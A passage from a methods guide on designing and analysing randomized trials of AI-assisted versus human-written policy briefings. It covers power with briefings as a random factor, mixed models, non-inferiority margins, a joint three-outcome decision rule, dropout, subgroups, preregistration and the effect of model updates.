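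Calibration is the hardest part to test, because the ministry can't plant false figures in documents that officials will use to decide how to spend money. It has to rely on errors the briefings already contain. Both versions would go through the ministry's normal review before publication. Two checkers would then re-examine every claim during the first week, while officials are answering the questions, and the ministry would send a correction as soon as the checkers found a mistake. With eight briefings, each version may contain only a handful of errors, so this would give a rough first estimate of whether officials doubt the right claims.

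To measure later action, the ministry could search the teams' budget proposals over the following year for figures from the briefings. It would count how many proposals used a correct figure, how many used one that the checkers had corrected, and how many officials went back to the original study first.

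## Analysing the results and deciding what they show

Suppose several ministries are deciding together whether their analysts should use AI to write four-page briefings. They commission a human-only and an AI-assisted version of each briefing, and each official reads one version of one briefing. Both groups of readers, or arms, therefore cover the same briefings. Comprehension scores run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points among officials who read the same text. The ministries would not change how they work for a gain of less than 5 points.

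### How many officials and how many briefings

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If AI helped equally with every briefing, the ministries could use the standard formula:

readers per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² ÷ difference² = 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 25 = 251

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

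But the briefings are a sample too. Suppose the gain averages 5 points and varies between briefings with a standard deviation of 5 points. As in the earlier calculation for reviews, the uncertainty then has one part from readers and a second from documents:

standard error² = 2 × 20² ÷ readers per arm + 5² ÷ briefings

With 251 readers per arm and 20 briefings, the squared standard error is 3.19 + 1.25 = 4.44, so the standard error is 2.11 points. A true gain of 5 points is 2.37 standard errors. Subtracting 1.96 leaves 0.41, and 66% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.41, so the power is 66%.

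For 80% power, the gain has to be 2.8 standard errors, so the squared standard error can be at most (5 ÷ 2.8)² = 3.189. The 20 briefings contribute 1.25 of that, which leaves 1.939 for the readers, and 800 ÷ 1.939 gives 413 readers per arm. With only one briefing, that briefing alone would contribute 25, so even with millions of readers the power would be about 17%.

| Briefings | Readers needed per arm |
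|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 1,162 |
| 20 | 413 |
| 40 | 313 |
| 100 | 273 |

(The figure for ten briefings is somewhat too low, because the bell curve is a poor approximation for such a small sample.)

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that this ceiling on power exists in many kinds of experiment. It cites research on judging deception, where studies had 80 participants on average but only 12 people or items to judge.

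The plan depends heavily on how much the gain varies, which the ministries don't know in advance. If the standard deviation were 8 points instead of 5, even 20 briefings would be too few, however many officials read them. A cautious planner would therefore add briefings before adding officials.

Power also depends on both arms reading about the same subjects. If each arm had its own subjects, one might happen to get the easier ones. With 20 briefings per arm, and difficulty varying between briefings with a standard deviation of 10 points, power with 413 readers per arm would fall from 80% to about 29%.

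*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI. With 20 briefings, this would raise the number of readers needed per arm from 413 to about 1,270. With 40 briefings, about 640 readers per arm would be enough to meet the stricter threshold. That threshold makes sense for a claim that a whole field will build on, but less so for the ministries, which would also lose out if they wrongly rejected a better briefing.

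### The mixed model

Once the scores are in, the analysis has to reflect the same two sources of uncertainty. The usual tool is a mixed model, which breaks each score into parts:

score = average + gain × version + briefing's difficulty + briefing's extra gain × version + reader

Here *version* is ½ for an AI-assisted text and −½ for a human-only one. The average and the gain are fixed numbers that researchers want to estimate. The other three parts vary at random, and the model is called "mixed" because it has both kinds. For example, a briefing on pension law might be 10 points harder than average, averaged over its two versions, and the gain from AI might be 4 points larger than usual. The last part is how far an official scores above or below what the rest of the model predicts. Because each official reads only one briefing, the model can't separate the official's ability from luck on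 the day.

The power formulas from Judd and colleagues code the two versions as 1 and −1, so their coefficient is half the difference between versions. A standard deviation of 5 points in that difference therefore becomes 2.5 in the formulas. Entering 5 would make the power with 251 readers per arm appear to be 42% instead of 66%.

Leaving out the briefing's extra gain makes it easier to mistake chance results for real effects. If AI made no difference on average, an analysis that corrected only for difficulty would still find a "significant" effect about one time in eight with 413 readers per arm, instead of one in 20. With 4,000 readers per arm, it would find one nearly half the time, because the extra readers make the estimate more precise only for these particular 20 briefings.

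### Better, no worse or the same

A confidence interval can support three different claims about the AI-assisted version. It is superior if the whole interval lies above zero. It is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that the ministries have agreed to accept. It is equivalent if the whole interval lies between that loss and a gain of the same size. With a margin of 5 points:

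| Measured difference | 95% confidence interval | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 3 to 9 | Superior |
| +1 | −2 to 4 | Equivalent |
| −2 | −3.5 to −0.5 | Equivalent, though slightly worse |
| +1 | −12 to 14 | None of the three |

The second and fourth results are both "not statistically significant". The fourth is roughly what a study with 20 readers per arm would produce, and it is compatible with either a large gain or a serious loss. Readers therefore can't conclude anything from "no significant difference" without seeing the interval. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* explains how to test for equivalence, with one test against each end of the acceptable range.

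Non-inferiority is a useful aim when the new version has another advantage. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of a simpler operation that surgeons expect to work about as well as the standard one. A briefing that takes less time to write is a similar case.

According to *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, researchers must set the noninferiority margin while planning the trial and justify it from existing studies or clinical relevance. The European Medicines Agency adds that no rule can cover every situation.

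Cuzick and Sasieni (2022) point out in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* that most such trials have no untreated group, which can make it hard to tell whether the new treatment works at all. If officials score 55 without reading either briefing and 60 after reading the human-only one, an AI-assisted briefing that taught them almost nothing would produce a score just under 5 points lower than the human-only one and still be within the margin. The margin should therefore be well below the gain from the human-only briefing, which researchers can measure only if some officials read neither version.

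For their Cochrane summaries, Ágústsdóttir and colleagues set a margin of 1 point on the ten-point rating scales in advance. But they compared the ratings using a simple test of difference, which doesn't account for the same 13 people having supplied all of them.

### One rule for three outcomes

The ministries care about more than comprehension, so they agree on a joint rule before the study starts. They will adopt AI-assisted briefings only if all three of these hold:

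- Comprehension is better, with the whole confidence interval above zero.
- Overconfidence is no worse, with the interval entirely below a rise of 5 points.
- Officials miss no more of the serious errors that researchers planted, with the interval entirely below a rise of 10 points.

Combining the three into one weighted score instead could let a large gain in comprehension hide an increase in missed errors. The joint rule also needs no correction for multiple tests, because passing one test by luck isn't enough. By contrast, declaring success if any of three independent outcomes shows a significant difference would produce a false alarm about 14% of the time.

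The price of the joint rule is lower power. Suppose overconfidence varies between officials by 15 points and its gap between versions varies across briefings by 4. Suppose also that officials miss 60% of serious errors with either version, with a gap that varies across briefings by 10 points. If AI really raises comprehension by 5 points and does no harm, the chance of passing is:

| | 20 briefings, 413 readers per arm | 30 briefings, 650 readers per arm |
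|---|---|---|
| Comprehension better | 80% | 94% |
| Overconfidence no worse | 95% | 99% |
| Missed errors no worse | 69% | 86% |
| All three, if independent | 53% | 80% |

A study planned around comprehension alone would reject a better briefing about half the time. Missed errors take the most readers to measure because each official either catches the planted error or doesn't, which provides much less information than a score. The ministries would prefer a margin of 5 points for missed errors too, but that would take about 1,500 readers per arm even if the gap were the same for every briefing. They choose a margin of 10 points, with 30 briefings and 650 readers per arm. Accepting up to ten extra missed errors per hundred is questionable, and a hospital testing drug instructions should not do it.

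The ministries need a yes-or-no answer, because they will either change how they write briefings or not. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that nobody needs such an answer from studies of how AI changes what people can do, so formal hypothesis tests make no sense for them and researchers should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour. That argument is a good reason to interview some officials as well, since a failed test on missed errors won't show why officials missed them.

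### Four possible results

| Result | Comprehension | Overconfidence | Missed serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 (3.2 to 8.8) | +1 (−1.2 to 3.2) | −1 (−7.4 to 5.4) |
| B | +6 (3.2 to 8.8) | +9 (6.8 to 11.2) | +14 (7.6 to 20.4) |
| C | +1 (−1.8 to 3.8) | 0 (−2.2 to 2.2) | 0 (−6.4 to 6.4) |
| D | +6 (3.2 to 8.8) | +1 (−1.2 to 3.2) | +5 (−1.4 to 11.4) |

Result A passes, and the ministries adopt AI-assisted briefings. The interval starts at 3.2, so the ministries have shown that the gain is above zero, but not that it is at least the 5 points they hoped for.

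Result B rightly fails the rule, because officials understand the briefings better but are worse at judging them, like the readers of the smoother review in the first section. The sensible next step is to check how the doubtful claims changed in the AI-assisted version. If the hedges were lost, an editor can restore them, but the ministries then have to test the new version on officials who haven't seen the old one.

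Result C also fails, because comprehension is no better. Yet it is strong evidence that the two versions are equivalent to within 5 points. If AI saves time, as it did in the Behavioural Insights Team's comparison, the ministries may want to adopt it anyway. That would be justified if the plan already included a second rule for this case, with its own margin for comprehension and a minimum saving in hours. If the ministries wrote that rule after seeing the result, they could make it fit almost any result they wanted to approve.

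Result D is the most awkward because the study has neither shown that AI-assisted briefings lead officials to miss more errors nor ruled out an increase of more than 10 points. The ministries should not report this as evidence of harm or of safety. A second study could use more briefings and concentrate on planted errors.

### People who drop out

Random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start, but they can become different if people leave. Suppose weaker readers, who would score 45 on average, give up more often on the human-only version:

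| | Human-only version | AI-assisted version |
|---|---|---|
| Share who drop out | 25% | 10% |
| Average among those who finish | 65 | 65 |
| Average if everyone had finished | 60 | 63 |

The AI-assisted version is 3 points better, but comparing only those who finished shows no difference. The mixed model won't correct this. It can handle missing scores, but Judd and colleagues note that its estimates are unbiased only if the scores are missing at random, which they call "a highly dubious assumption".

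METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into an extreme form of the problem. It paid software developers to do their own tasks and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

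The ministries should report how many officials dropped out of each arm and when. They could also pay a random sample of dropouts to come back for a short test, or recalculate the result under unfavourable assumptions, as the Turin researchers did with their discharge letters. Giving up is also a result, since an official who abandons a briefing in a study would probably abandon it at work.

### Claims about particular groups

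Suppose the gain is 5 points for new officials (1.4 to 8.6) and 2 points for experienced ones (−1.6 to 5.6). The difference between the two gains is 3 points, with an interval from about −1.3 to 7.3, so chance could explain it. The results therefore don't show that AI helps only newcomers, even though only their gain is statistically significant.

Detecting a difference in gain between two equal groups of readers takes about four times as many readers as detecting an overall gain of the same size. Each group is half the sample, so its estimate has twice the variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Comparing many groups also makes false findings likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level is 64%.

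The ministries should name in advance two or three groups of readers to compare, and treat a difference found in any other group as something to test in the next study. For example, if officials who read in a second language seem to do much worse with AI analysis, the ministries should test more of them rather than dismiss the finding because nobody predicted it.

### Registering the plan

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The ministries' plan would include how they chose the briefings, the prompt and the editing rules, the questions and marking scheme, the rules for excluding people and handling dropouts, the mixed model, and the joint rule with its margins.

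Such detail is necessary because reasonable analysts make different choices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a project in which 74% of reanalyses of social and behavioural studies reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original numbers. Researchers can still change their plans after registering them, but others can see that they did. If a question turns out to have two correct answers, the ministries should drop it, say so, and report the result with and without it.

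### How long a result lasts

Experts who had run studies of AI's effects on human performance said that a model can change without notice during a study (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*). A study of finished documents is less exposed to this problem than one with a live chatbot, because the ministries can produce all 30 drafts in the same week and store them. The result will still be about the model that wrote the drafts. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month study will probably report on a model that analysts have stopped using.

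Results can change quickly. In early 2025, experienced developers in METR's first experiment took 19% longer with AI (between 2% and 39% longer). Ten of them took part in a second experiment, which started that August, and took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). METR considers the second figure unreliable because some people and tasks were missing from the experiment, and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

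A newer model is likely to improve comprehension and accuracy. It is less likely to improve calibration, because readers who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one. The ministries could therefore run an accuracy check on every new model and repeat the reader study once a year, starting with overconfidence and missed errors. They can't rerun the study like an automated benchmark because each repetition needs new participants, as one expert pointed out to Paskov and colleagues. It also needs new briefings. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a fresh sample of materials, often a larger one, to make sure that the first result did not depend on quirks of the originals.

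Each repetition should keep a human-only arm. If the ministries compared each new model only with the previous one, three models in a row could each lose 4 points and still pass a 5-point margin, leaving officials 12 points worse off in total.

### Questions for judging a published claim

A careful claim names its readers, texts, comparator and date. Result A might read: "Among officials in these ministries, four-page briefings that analysts wrote with this model in January raised comprehension by 6 points (3.2 to 8.8) over briefings written without AI, in a test straight after reading." When a claim is vaguer than that, these questions help:

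1. Did the human author write for the same readers, with a fair amount of time?
2. Did researchers test understanding, or only ask people how clear the text felt?
3. Could the questions have favoured one version?
4. How many documents were there, and did the analysis allow for differences between them?
5. If the claim is "no difference", does the confidence interval rule out a loss that would matter?
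6. Could readers tell the wrong claims from the right ones?
7. How many people dropped out of each group?
8. Did the researchers choose the main outcome, the margins and the subgroups before they saw the data?
9. Which model wrote the text, when, and how much did a person change?
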